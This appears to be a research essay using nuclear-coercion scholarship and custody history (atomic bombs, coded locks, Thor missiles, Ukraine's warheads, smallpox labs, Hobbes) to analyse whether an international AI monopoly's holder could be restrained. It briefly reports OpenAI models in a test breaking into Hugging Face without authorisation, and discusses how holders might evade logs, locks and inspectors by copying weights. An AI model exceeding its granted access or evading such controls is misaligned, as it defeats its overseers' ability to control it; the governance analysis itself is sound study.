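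Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran Kroenig's analysis in *Survivability not Superiority*. In his published results, a link between nuclear superiority and winning crises as strong as the one he found would have appeared by chance only about 0.3 per cent of the time if superiority made no difference. Correcting a data error raised this to 4 per cent, and using a method better suited to small samples raised it to 7 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. They found a more consistent link between winning and having weapons that could survive an enemy's first strike, though they warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few crises. If they are right, a target's ability to retaliate matters more than the size of its opponent's nuclear lead.

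Kroenig (2013), writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, found Sechser and Fuhrmann's data implausible. Some of their supplementary results suggest that militarily weaker states make more successful threats, which he said contradicted 2,000 years of scholarship. They answered that weak states often resist strong ones to protect their reputations or to please voters. Kroenig also accused them of ignoring brinkmanship, but the chapter in *Standoffs* tests one part of it, whether nuclear weapons make states bolder. Nuclear challengers made shows of force in 78 per cent of cases and nonnuclear challengers in 74 per cent, so nuclear weapons did not seem to make much difference.

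A more serious weakness is that Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly studied threats by nuclear states, not threats to use nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 draft of an article that *Security Studies* published in 2026, Downes and Glaser found a nuclear threat in only six of the fifty pairs that had a nuclear challenger. They identified ten threats since 1945 that demanded a change and signaled that nuclear weapons might be used. Three plausibly succeeded: those against Japan in 1945, against the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and against China in 1969, when a second Soviet threat brought it back to talks about the border. Even in the Cuban case, the Soviet Union gained something, because Washington agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey.

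Three successes out of ten is close to the average for threats of all kinds, but with so few cases, reclassifying one crisis changes the rate by 10 percentage points. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* on Sechser and Fuhrmann's book reports a reviewer's concern, illustrated with Cuba, that results may depend on which state researchers label the challenger. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises do not all work the same way, so it is unsurprising that findings vary with the choice of cases and methods.

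### Threats that leave no record

All these studies include only disputes that somebody noticed. If a target gives in before anyone threatens it, there may be no crisis to count. The targets that do end up in a crisis are then likely to be the stubborn ones, and threats against them will fail more often. Researchers call this a selection effect. Fearon (2002) similarly warned that crises in which a challenge has already occurred are poor evidence of how well deterrent threats prevent challenges in general.

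The distortion could be large. Suppose that a nuclear state wants something from each of 100 countries. Sixty give in as soon as they learn what it wants, and it threatens the other 40, of which 8 comply. Its recorded success rate is 20 per cent, but it has got what it wanted from 68 countries. When a state without nuclear weapons makes the same demands, 10 countries give in early and 29 of the remaining 90 comply when threatened. Its recorded rate is 32 per cent, but it has got what it wanted from only 39 countries. These invented numbers reproduce the rates that Sechser and Fuhrmann found, even though the nuclear state in the example succeeds far more often.

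Sechser and Fuhrmann checked in several ways whether selection was hiding an advantage for nuclear states. They asked whether nuclear states had made harder demands, and found that 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands were about territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent of other states' demands. Their conclusion also held in a statistical model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat succeeds. These results make a large hidden advantage less likely. But such a model can only draw on what the researchers measured, and nobody has a record of the cases in which a target gave in before a demand was made.

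In *General Nuclear Compellence*, Anderson, Debs and Monteiro (2019) argue that a new nuclear state's enemies may offer concessions to avoid a crisis, and its allies may offer more protection or accept more independence. They expect the effect to be greatest for weak states with little support from allies, because they are the most likely to need their nuclear weapons. They looked for such concessions after France, China, Israel and South Africa acquired the bomb. After France did, for example, Washington had to accept a more independent French policy.

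Downes and Glaser reply that three of the four cases involve gains from allies. The fourth is a concession from an enemy, the American decision to recognise communist China, but the United States had other reasons for that, such as isolating the Soviet Union. They also doubt that silent concessions to nuclear enemies are common. Nobody expects a nuclear threat over a minor matter, so the concessions would have to be large, and historians would notice them. A target also has good reason to wait for an explicit threat, which may never come.

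The years of American nuclear monopoly support this reply. *Standoffs* includes no American threats from before 1949 among its successes or failures, so statistics cannot show whether Washington's threats were failing or unnecessary. But a Soviet retreat from Poland or Romania, even a silent one, would have been obvious, and none took place. Smaller concessions, such as a softer negotiating position, would be much harder to detect.

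### Why states without the bomb fight states that have it

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. China fought the United States in Korea in 1950, 14 years before its own first nuclear test. One explanation for such confrontations is that nobody expects nuclear weapons to be used, but Avey (2019) objects in *Tempting Fate* that this doesn't explain why leaders would believe this when their countries' survival might depend on it. His case studies cover both of these confrontations, as well as those of Iraq and the Soviet Union with the United States, the latter during the American nuclear monopoly.

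Avey argues that using nuclear weapons has serious drawbacks for the state that uses them, so a nuclear state will consider it only when it badly needs to. In *Lessons from Conflicts Between Nuclear and Non-Nuclear States*, a review of Avey's book, Lanoszka (2020) stresses the balance of conventional forces. A nuclear state with much stronger conventional forces can defend its vital interests without a nuclear strike, which gives a weak opponent more room to challenge it. A strong opponent has to be more careful, because it might make the nuclear state desperate enough to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe, which may help explain why it blockaded Berlin but did not storm it.

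If this argument is right, an international AI body would not necessarily be harmless just because it had no army. If it had no other means of enforcing its rules, it might have to rely on its special capability more often than a superpower would. Targets might then find its threats easier to believe, much as Anderson and colleagues expect weak states to gain most from the bomb. But the body would also find it harder to defend its buildings and staff against a state it had threatened, so more credible threats would not guarantee that it could coerce anyone.

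### What carries over to AI

The comparison with nuclear weapons fits an AI-designed pathogen best and hacking least. Such a pathogen would share the bomb's worst drawbacks as a tool of coercion and would be even harder to aim.

| Feature | American atomic bombs, 1945–1949 | Exclusive control of decisive hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | destroy a large part of a city | can disable one ministry or firm, though damage may spread |
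| Deniability | none, since only one state has the bomb | little, for the same reason |
| Repeatability | a few bombs at first, later dozens | many attacks, unless targets disconnect or repair their systems |
| Speed | about a day to assemble, then a long flight | seconds once inside, but perhaps months of preparation |
| Use short of mass killing | hardly possible, except as a demonstration | normal |

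Attacks using AI can be precise and need not kill anyone, which removes much of what made nuclear threats hard to believe. The holder would also come closer to meeting Sechser and Fuhrmann's two conditions, because it would suffer less from carrying out an attack and could sometimes seize what it wanted, such as data or money, though not territory. But the milder harm gives the target less reason to give in, which helps explain why states have won so few concessions by hacking.

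A holder that can attack repeatedly can keep up the pressure on a target that refuses. But it can also keep making new demands, which strengthens Stalin's reason for refusing.

Even if a sole holder could act deniably, that would do little to help it coerce others, because a target has to know who is making a demand in order to comply with it.

Speed matters most when it comes with surprise. Downes and Glaser distinguish nuclear threats that a target could foresee from those it could not. A state that enters a dispute knowing its opponent has the bomb has usually already decided that the risk is worth taking, so the size of the arsenal is a poor predictor of who will win. A state that learns of the weapon only in the middle of a conflict, as Japan did in 1945, has to reconsider its position, and a one-sided advantage is then more likely to make it give in. Self-improving AI could produce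 such surprises repeatedly. A holder that revealed a new way into an enemy's command systems during a crisis would be in a better position to coerce than the United States was in 1948, when everyone had known about the bomb for three years.

Hacking also weakens one of Downes and Glaser's arguments against hidden concessions, that nobody expects a nuclear threat over anything small. A company or minor state might well expect a holder to disrupt its computers over a licence or a United Nations vote. The company or state could quietly change its position beforehand, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell this from an ordinary change of mind.

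## Custody without a right of use

From January 1947 until the American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, a civilian agency had custody of the country's atomic bombs, not the generals who planned atomic attacks on the Soviet Union, and only the president could order their use. Defenders of a narrow AI monopoly want a similar division. They argue that targets have little to fear from a body that keeps a dangerous capability without any right to use it, so the critics' CHARTER FAILURE premise is false. Whether this works depends on what the custodian could do if it ignored the rules, and on who can change its orders.

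### Possession, ability, authority and the power to authorise

A body said to "control" a capability may have any of four things. It may have possession, with the bomb, virus or model in its own building. It may have the practical ability to make it work against a target. It may have authority, which is a recognised right to use it that way, or the power to authorise, which is the right to give that authority to someone else. In a hospital, a storekeeper might keep the morphine and any nurse might be able to inject it, but a nurse has the authority to do so only with a prescription, which a doctor writes.

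A custodian that has no right to use a capability but is able to use it can still frighten others into complying. Suppose a target would lose 100 units in an attack and 10 by complying, and that complying would make it safe. An unrestricted holder would attack after 30 per cent of refusals. If its charter forbids attacks and it would obey the charter half the time, the chance falls to 15 per cent. The expected loss from refusing is then 15 units, more than the 10 lost by complying, so the target still complies. Suppose instead that the holder cannot attack unless other parties unlock the capability, and that they would agree one time in twenty. The chance falls to 1.5 per cent and the expected loss to 1.5 units, so the target refuses. This restriction protects the target better because it doesn't depend on the holder's obedience, though it does depend on the other parties withholding their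 agreement.

### Bombs that the generals did not hold

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of American atomic bombs to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and let the president direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, that clause concerned custody and did not regulate use. Truman had claimed the decision on use for himself on 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing. No formal policy confirmed this until September 1948, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. Before then, he kept control mainly because the armed forces did not have the bombs.

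The armed forces wanted custody of nuclear weapons. In May 1948 their liaison committee defined custody as six duties, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The custodian would account for the weapons, guard them, inspect them, make simple repairs, and make them available for training and for scientific study. The list did not include deciding when to use them.

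On 21 July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to give the military custody of the atomic bomb. According to *Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), a record of the meeting, the military argued mainly that the people who would deliver the bomb needed to be familiar with it and that authority should not be split. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, answered that the bomb was not simply another weapon. In his notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948), Lilienthal recorded the army secretary's complaint that 98 per cent of atomic spending went on weapons, which made no sense "if we aren't going to use them". Lilienthal doubted that this would have reassured a president who was wondering whether to trust the military with such weapons. Truman, who had told Forrestal a few days earlier that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant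 colonel" deciding when to drop one, refused the request.

In practice, the Commission and the armed forces were less separate than Truman's refusal suggests. By 1950 the storage site known as Baker had 11 Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, including two assembly teams of 77 and some 200 guards. According to the Pentagon's history, the Commission could not have done the work without them, and at least one commissioner came to think of its custody as "an empty concept". Eleven civilians could hardly have stopped 500 soldiers from taking the bombs, so the weapons at Baker stayed in civilian custody mostly because the armed forces obeyed orders.

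The military then gained formal custody in stages. Truman let it have non-nuclear parts in 1950 and nine complete bombs in 1951. By the time Eisenhower left office in 1961, it held about 90 per cent of some 18,000 weapons (Wellerstein, 2012, *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*). Wellerstein finds no single decision behind the change. The Soviet Union had acquired the bomb, war plans required faster action, and later commissioners fought less hard to keep custody. Engineers also began to seal the nuclear core inside the weapon, which made separate storage impossible. Wellerstein adds that they could have chosen other designs if civilian custody had been the main concern. From 1957 Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies.

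The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the guardians*, describes this as a move from assertive to delegative control. Under assertive control, civilians keep the means of using the weapons out of military hands, while under delegative control they rely on the military to obey. Feaver traces the change to a conflict between two demands, that the weapons "always" work when the president gives the order and "never" work otherwise. Measures that serve one demand often make the other harder to meet. His history also records a return to assertive control between 1959 and 1962.

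The founders of an AI monopoly would face the same conflict. If a cyberattack spread within minutes, or a new pathogen within days, the holder's staff could reasonably ask for faster access to the model. The founders might agree each time, and their charter could fail without anyone breaking it.

Civilian custody also did little to protect foreign targets. Truman could order the Commission, which had worked out emergency transfer procedures with the military, to hand over the bombs. The arrangement slowed preparations for an attack and protected the president from his own generals, but it gave Stalin little reason to be less afraid of the United States. Similarly, an AI charter that lets the founders authorise attacks would protect outsiders from the holder's staff but not from the founders.

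### Coded locks and second keys

In the late 1950s, the United States began to station nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, and American law required that Americans keep custody of them. American inspectors who visited a German airfield in about 1960 found a fully armed aircraft ready for take-off, with a German pilot in the cockpit and an 18-year-old American sentry beside it with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead. The United States had legal custody of the bomb, but the German pilot had most of what he needed to use it.

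President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in NATO commands in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims for such a lock, in order of difficulty:

1. to stop one mentally disturbed person from using a weapon;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle;
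4. to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner expected the available locks to give strong protection against a disturbed individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. The locks could not fully achieve the fourth aim, because somebody with enough time might work round them. Fully achieving it would take weapons that destroyed themselves if tampered with. Later designs went some way towards this by disabling the weapon after too many wrong codes, after which only the factory could restore it.

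A lock separates possessing a weapon from being able to use it only while someone else has the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the code. If the American officer guarding the weapon held it, readiness and control would be the same as before the locks. This was a selling point for commanders who feared delay, but it also meant that one message giving the officer the code could end the separation. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, a claim the Air Force has denied.

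Britain and the United States used a different arrangement for 60 Thor missiles, which began to arrive in Britain in 1958. British crews manned the missiles and Americans looked after the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This Week in History US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*. To launch a missile, an officer from each country had to turn a key. The governments also agreed on how they would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces with American warheads, as *A matter of joint decision* describes.

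The two keys gave each country a veto over the 60 Thor missiles, which is more than a promise to consult. But the United States had many other nuclear weapons, and it refused to give Britain a veto over their use from bases elsewhere. The second key prevented the United States from launching the Thors without British consent, but it gave almost no protection to a country that feared American bombers. Similarly, a perfect lock on an AI model would give almost no protection against its holder if the holder had an unlocked copy in another building.

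### What Ukraine gained from warheads it could not launch

Ukraine had the opposite problem from Truman's generals. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the new state had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil but could not launch it. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, nobody denied that launch authority remained in Moscow. Ukraine might have tried to change this, since its factories had built many of the missiles. Some members of its parliament wanted to take operational control, according to UNITED24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace*.

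Ukraine mostly used the warheads to bargain. Budjeryn (2022) explains that Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed fairly quickly to give up their weapons, whereas important figures in Ukraine disputed Russia's claim to be the only heir to the Soviet arsenal, called Ukraine a legitimate owner and wanted to negotiate hard. Arms Control Association's *Inheriting the Bomb*, a review of her book, says that the president and defence ministry claimed ownership to obtain money and security guarantees. A passage from the book, quoted in NTI's *Risky Business*, describes the weapons as an asset that could partly make up for Ukraine's losses, rather than as an active military force. Ukraine also hoped for international recognition, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*.

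Ukraine had signed a protocol in May 1992 requiring it to send the warheads to Russia, but it could still delay. In April 1993, 162 Ukrainian politicians listed 13 further conditions for ratifying START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons. They wanted help with the cost of dismantling the weapons and payment for the uranium inside them. In January 1994, Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on terms that included compensation, mainly fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use or threaten force against it (Giacomo, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, 2022). The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

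Ukraine had leverage because the other countries badly wanted the weapons removed and it could refuse. Sinovets and Budjeryn's *Interpreting the Bomb* questions the assumption that every state sees nuclear weapons as American deterrence experts do. A warhead that Kyiv could not fire was still worth money, and governments could still fear theft, an accident or the failure of START.

This case suggests that possessing weapons without being able to use them can give a state leverage, but the leverage was narrow. Ukraine mainly gained payment for the material, help with disarmament and promises about its security, all closely tied to the weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan, which bargained less, received similar promises and a share of the compensation, though they may have benefited from Ukraine's stubbornness. It is also unclear how much of the leverage came from possession alone, because other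 governments could not rule out that Ukraine would learn to use the weapons.

If an AI project divided its keys or data centres among several countries, each would gain some leverage of this kind. If MacAskill's nine founders needed six votes to decrypt a model, any four could block decryption. They could hold up a vaccine project until the others paid them or dropped a complaint. This danger would be much smaller than that posed by a holder free to attack, but the founders would create it by dividing control.

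### Two laboratories with smallpox

After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two collections. One is in Atlanta, and the other was in Moscow until it moved to Siberia in 1994. A WHO committee reviews proposals for research on the live virus, and WHO inspectors visit both sites. An international treaty bans using the virus as a weapon.

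The laboratories therefore hold the virus and have limited authority to study it, but no authority to use it against anyone. They can also grow it, because drug and vaccine research requires that. No known safeguard could let a scientist grow the virus for a drug test but stop them from growing it for an attack.

The main evidence of abuse comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992. He said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox by the ton for weapons, including in the 1980s, when Moscow was one of the two authorised custodians. If he was right, a ban on use did not stop a custodian that could break it. Neither government is known to have used its stock to extract concessions, but this is weak evidence that the rules worked, because smallpox would be a poor weapon for coercion anyway. It spreads, and other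 countries have vaccines.

The holders of the two official smallpox collections may not have exclusive control of the virus either. In 2014 workers at an American government laboratory in Maryland found forgotten vials from the 1950s, at least two of which contained live smallpox virus. In 2018 Canadian researchers described in a published paper how they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered from a company. Inspectors at the two official sites can't find forgotten vials elsewhere or stop a skilled team from recreating smallpox.

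### The international plans of 1946

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report tried to solve a harder problem than custody within one government. It proposed an international authority that would run both the mines and the plants that made material for bombs. Because a country could seize any plant on its own territory, the report proposed spreading the plants among nations, so that seizing those within its borders would give a country no great lead. The seizure would also be an obvious warning to the other countries, which would still have their own plants with which to respond.

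This plan depended less on compliance than a ban on use does, because it assumed that a host country might break the rules and tried to ensure that it would gain little by doing so. It would have worked best among large countries with similar plants. A country with no plants would have had to hope that others would defend it.

Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, added that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. It also objected that it could not count on the goodwill of the authority's majority, which could interfere throughout the Soviet economy. The United Nations commission approved the American position in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

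The vote shows that the Soviet government's worry about being outnumbered was reasonable, even though it also had other reasons to keep inspectors out and was already building a bomb. Spreading the plants across countries protects members from a host country that breaks the rules, but it doesn't protect a member or an outsider from a majority that legally uses the authority against them.

### What separation would take for AI

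While the model in MacAskill's design is in storage, the six-vote rule could stop whoever holds it from using it at least as well as a coded lock stops whoever holds a bomb from detonating it. The arrangement looks more like the smallpox laboratories once the model is running.

| Case | Possession | Practical ability to use | Authority to use | Power to authorise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
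| American bombs, 1948 | Atomic Energy Commission | the air force, once it has the bombs | the air force, on the president's order | the president |
| Thor missiles in Britain | British crews and American warhead staff | only the two together | only the two together | the two governments |
| Warheads in Ukraine, 1992 | units on Ukrainian soil | units under Moscow's command | the same units, on Moscow's order | Moscow |
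| Smallpox | two laboratories | the same laboratories | research only | the WHO, for research only |
| AI model while running | data-centre staff | data-centre staff, unless other controls stop them | permitted tasks only | six of nine founders |

Accounting for weapons came first in the 1948 list of custody duties. It works because a stolen bomb is missing from the inventory, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Emery-Xu and colleagues note how easily people can copy, share and steal software and data. A holder could slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy, which gives guards time to notice. But this limit would not stop an employee who walked out with a hard drive, or a government that ordered its data centre to make a second copy.

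The use of a model can also be invisible from outside. The world would have learned within hours if an American crew had dropped an atomic bomb without orders. A data centre searching a foreign bank's software for flaws shows no outward sign of it, and the bank may notice nothing before an attack begins, or even after it.

The staff who keep a model working can often run it, much as the soldiers at Baker could assemble the bombs they maintained. They may also give it more freedom than anyone intended, as OpenAI did in the test from which its models broke into Hugging Face without authorisation.

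Custody is hardest to separate from use when the capability is needed for defense. The Atomic Energy Commission could guard a bomb for years without exploding it, but a project meant to find software flaws before criminals do has to run its hacking model every day. The search for a flaw is the same whether the staff mean to report it or exploit it. If the founders forbid the holder to run the model at all, they lose most of the protection that justified the monopoly.

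Split authorisation would have to protect the model while it is running as well as while it is stored. Cryptographers can divide a key into nine pieces so that any six can rebuild it but five reveal nothing about it. But if six founders rebuild the key on an ordinary computer, the computer's operator can keep a copy and use it again without asking them. The founders would need hardware that uses the key without releasing it, and enough access to that hardware to check that the manufacturer had left no backdoor.

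The holder could also divide the work among its staff. Emery-Xu and his co-authors discuss letting users send requests to an advanced AI model and receive answers without having the model itself. The holder could treat its own analysts this way, giving them no access to the weights, and deny engineers with access to the machines any right to send requests. An attack would then require people from both groups, or a manager who could command both.

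The protection provided by a six-vote requirement depends on how independent the founders are. Suppose each of the nine has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an abusive threat. If they decide independently, the chance that at least six agree is about 1 in 16,000. If five always vote as a bloc, they need only one of the other four, and the chance rises to about 1 in 29. The Soviet Union's complaint in 1946 was essentially about such a bloc. A country outside the project would have even less protection, since all nine founders might share a grievance against it.

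The founding governments could not vote on every request either. If the model did 10,000 defensive tasks a day, they would have to approve whole categories and let the staff decide what belonged in them, which would again be delegative control. They could reserve their votes for a few steps that defence rarely needs, such as connecting the model to a live foreign network or turning a flaw into a working attack. Even these steps do not clearly separate attack from defence, because engineers sometimes build a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious.

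For everything else, the founders would depend on logs. A useful log would record every request and answer, including those of the engineers, and the holder's staff could not switch it off or edit it. Several founders would keep copies. Reviewers who checked a random 1 per cent of tasks would have a 1 per cent chance of finding any particular misused task, but about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in a campaign of 300 such tasks (1 − 0.99^300), assuming they would recognise misuse. Logs can therefore help reviewers expose a long campaign, but they may discover a one-off theft of the weights too late.

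Outside inspectors would have to confirm that the log was complete and that no unlocked copy was running elsewhere. But Emery-Xu et al. observe that while counting the explosives in a magazine does not reduce their number, "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal". An inspector who reads a list of unknown flaws could leak it or give it to their own country's spy agency.

A holder with no right to attack should lose less from this, because it has no legitimate need to stockpile flaws. The charter could require it to report each flaw to the software's owner within, say, 30 days. If it found 1,000 flaws a month, it would have about 1,000 unreported flaws at any time, rather than the 12,000 it would have after saving them up for a year. Inspectors could check old entries in the log against the owners' records without seeing the newest flaws. Some owners would be slow to make repairs,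 and the holder could still exploit a flaw during the first 30 days, but it could not secretly build the large stock that makes a hacking threat easy to sustain.

For weapons design, the founders could keep the model away from laboratories and factories, so its holder would have designs but no quick way to make anything. Vaccine research would need some exceptions.

Self-improving AI is the capability least suited to custody without a right of use. It is meant to run almost continuously and produce better models, and each new model may have abilities that the founders did not foresee when they listed the permitted tasks. The founders would have to lock each new model before anyone could run it freely, including the staff who had just trained it and needed to run it to find out what it could do.

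## Whether limits on the holder can be believed or enforced

Locks, votes and logs restrain a holder only if somebody can act when the holder breaks the rules. Whoever can do that has power over the holder, and may need restraining too. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes set out this problem in *Leviathan* (1651). If he was right, a charter that limits the holder only moves the danger to whoever enforces it.

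### Hobbes's regress

Hobbes spread the argument over several chapters. Put together, it has five steps:

1. A rule restrains a supreme power only if someone else can punish that power for breaking it.
2. Whoever can punish it is a greater power.
3. Either someone can punish this greater power or nobody can.
4. If someone can, they are greater still, and the same question arises about them.
5. The chain has to end, so it ends with a power that nobody can punish.

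Hobbes wrote in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth* that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". In *Of Civill Lawes* he argued that a ruler can't bind himself by making laws, because he can repeal them whenever he likes, and concluded that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* warns that anyone who wants to reduce a sovereign's power must submit to a greater one. *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution* adds that a judge placed above the sovereign is a new sovereign, who needs a third to punish him, "and so continually without end".

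Suppose nine founding governments can shut down an AI project that breaks its charter. On Hobbes's view, those governments are the supreme power, and a country outside the project has nine governments to fear instead of one project. Hobbes thought people should accept an unlimited ruler anyway, because civil war was worse. Critics of an AI monopoly can use his reasoning about enforcement to argue that nobody should create the holder.

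Hobbes also told a story about how people get round their own rules. The Athenians had made it a capital offence to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis. Solon pretended to be mad and proposed it in verse. An AI project that is forbidden to attack foreign computers could similarly describe an attack as a test of their defences.

### Several bodies with none supreme

The second step is the easiest to dispute. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in the 1980s that several bodies can limit one another on some matters without any of them being supreme on all of them. For example, a court can strike down the legislature's laws but has no army, while a president commands the army but needs the legislature to pay for it.

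*Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that a system like the American one may escape the regress if definite rules govern it. It adds that whoever has the authority to make a decision must also have the power to enforce it. A tribunal that could rule against an AI project but could not cut off its electricity would not meet this requirement.

Hobbes expected mixed governments to break into factions. The United States had a civil war, but its divided government has lasted more than two centuries, so such a system can be more durable than he thought.

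Rulers also depend on other people's obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that Hobbes let subjects resist when their lives were in danger. If each subject judges when that is, even Hobbes's absolute ruler needs enough of them to cooperate. *Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Hampton, 1995) connects modern democracy with the rule of law. In a democracy, people have agreed procedures for replacing their rulers, so they can withdraw their obedience without starting a war.

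Governments often obey courts that could not force them to. *hobbes on the international rule of law* cautions that it is hard to show that the law itself, international or domestic, causes this. A government may obey because its officials would refuse to disobey, or because it expects to need the court's support later. These reasons can disappear when the government becomes much stronger.

This is the main difficulty with applying the constitutional reply to AI. Hobbes wrote that people can judge how many allies they need for safety only by comparison with the enemy they fear. Suppose a holder has a strength of 10 and five bodies that check it have a strength of 3 each. Their combined strength is 15, so they can still restrain the holder if one withdraws (leaving 12), but not if two do (leaving 9). If the holder's strength doubles every year and theirs stays the same, it will overtake their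 combined strength in about seven months.

Some checks work even when the holder is much stronger in other ways. A government that can turn off a data centre's power does not need to be better at hacking than the model inside, but this check fails once the holder has a copy of the model running elsewhere. A project that needs thousands of engineers and guards is also limited by their ability to refuse orders, but AI could weaken that check by doing much of their work.

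A new AI project would need other people's chips, money and labour, so it would be more like a president under a constitution. If it used self-improving AI to replace these, it would become more like Hobbes's sovereign. The bodies that check it would have to act while they still could, possibly before it had broken any rule.

After that point, the holder would need its own reasons to keep its promises. Arvan argues in *Why Hobbes Cannot Limit the Leviathan* that a follower of Hobbes has to show how self-restraint serves the sovereign's own ends, and that neither Hobbes nor his modern interpreter Larry May does so.

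### Promises that a stronger holder could break

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival ("trampling"), even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They think such an advantage may not be possible. But a rival that feared one might start a preventive war to stop the United States before it became too strong.

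A company could provoke the same fear. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated a Go-playing program from DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, as an extension of American state power.

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe the promiser will keep. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to making one, which they call the power-shift problem and the type-shift problem.

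The power-shift problem is that a promise made today has to restrain a far more powerful future government. A penalty of $100 billion might deter a government now but seem trivial after AI has made its economy ten times larger. Other countries may not learn much from its past good behaviour either, because they could still punish it then.

The type-shift problem is that the government's aims may change. In Patell and Guest's model, a state's "type" is how much it would want to exploit its advantage. That desire may grow when new leaders take over, or when existing leaders get closer to dominance.

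Suppose a rival would lose 30 units in a preventive war and 100 if it were dominated. Even if the rival is certain that the present government is sincere, it is better off attacking if it sees more than a 30 per cent chance (30/100) that the government will turn aggressive before gaining the advantage.

Regular changes of leadership could make this worse. *Norberto Bobbio* answers Hobbes with a republic in which people take turns ruling and being ruled. The founders of an AI project could protect themselves from one another by rotating its leadership, but an outsider would have to trust every leader. If each of nine leaders independently had a 5 per cent chance of being aggressive, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that at least one was (1 − 0.95^9).

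### What an aggressive holder would copy

Governments often try to show that they are sincere by making sacrifices. Patell and Guest call this costly signalling. In their model, a state is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from harming others, or aggressive. Its rival can't tell which, so it sees the state's signal and then either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

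Suppose an aggressive holder would gain 100 by breaking its promise and lose 20 in reputation, for a net gain of 80. It would copy any signal of restraint that required giving up less than 80, then break the promise later. If a rival would also attack a holder that sent no signal, and the holder would lose 30 in the attack, the aggressive holder would give up as much as 110 to send the signal. A restrained holder would give up only as much as 30, because it gains only by avoiding the attack. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive holder from signaling would therefore also deter the restrained one.

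Hobbes observed that kings sometimes gave up powers in the hope of taking them back whenever they pleased. He thought this was a mistake, because foreign states would support whoever held the kings to their promises, as the French supported the English barons against King John. A holder with a decisive strategic advantage would have less to fear from such foreign support.

The timing of the holder's costs matters as much as their size. The next table shows this example if the signal costs the holder 90, on top of the 20 in reputation it loses by breaking its promise.

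| Type of signal | When the holder loses the 90 | Aggressive holder breaks promise | Aggressive holder keeps promise | Restrained holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost | now, whatever it does later | −10 | −90 | −90 |
| Instalment cost | later, whatever it does | −10 | −90 | −90 |
| Tying hands | only if it breaks its promise | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reducible cost | now, but it gets the 90 back if it keeps its promise | −10 | 0 | 0 |

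Sunk costs and instalment costs do not make the holder's promise credible in this setting. The aggressive holder would accept a result of −10 to avoid losing 30 in an attack, and after bearing the sunk cost it would still do better by breaking its promise. The restrained holder would rather suffer the attack than bear a sunk cost of 90. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, differ only in timing. Upkeep can show that a state means to defend an ally, but a state waiting for a chance to break its promise can also pay for it.

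Tying hands works much better in the table, because the aggressive holder now does better by keeping its promise. The rival can therefore rely on the promise without knowing which type it faces. But it is hard to find anyone who could impose such a loss. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, and Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which found that this can make assurances credible. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries usually punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, which matters little to a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think a government would still lose something by breaking its promise, since it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one, but that this loss would probably be too small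 to make the promise credible on its own.

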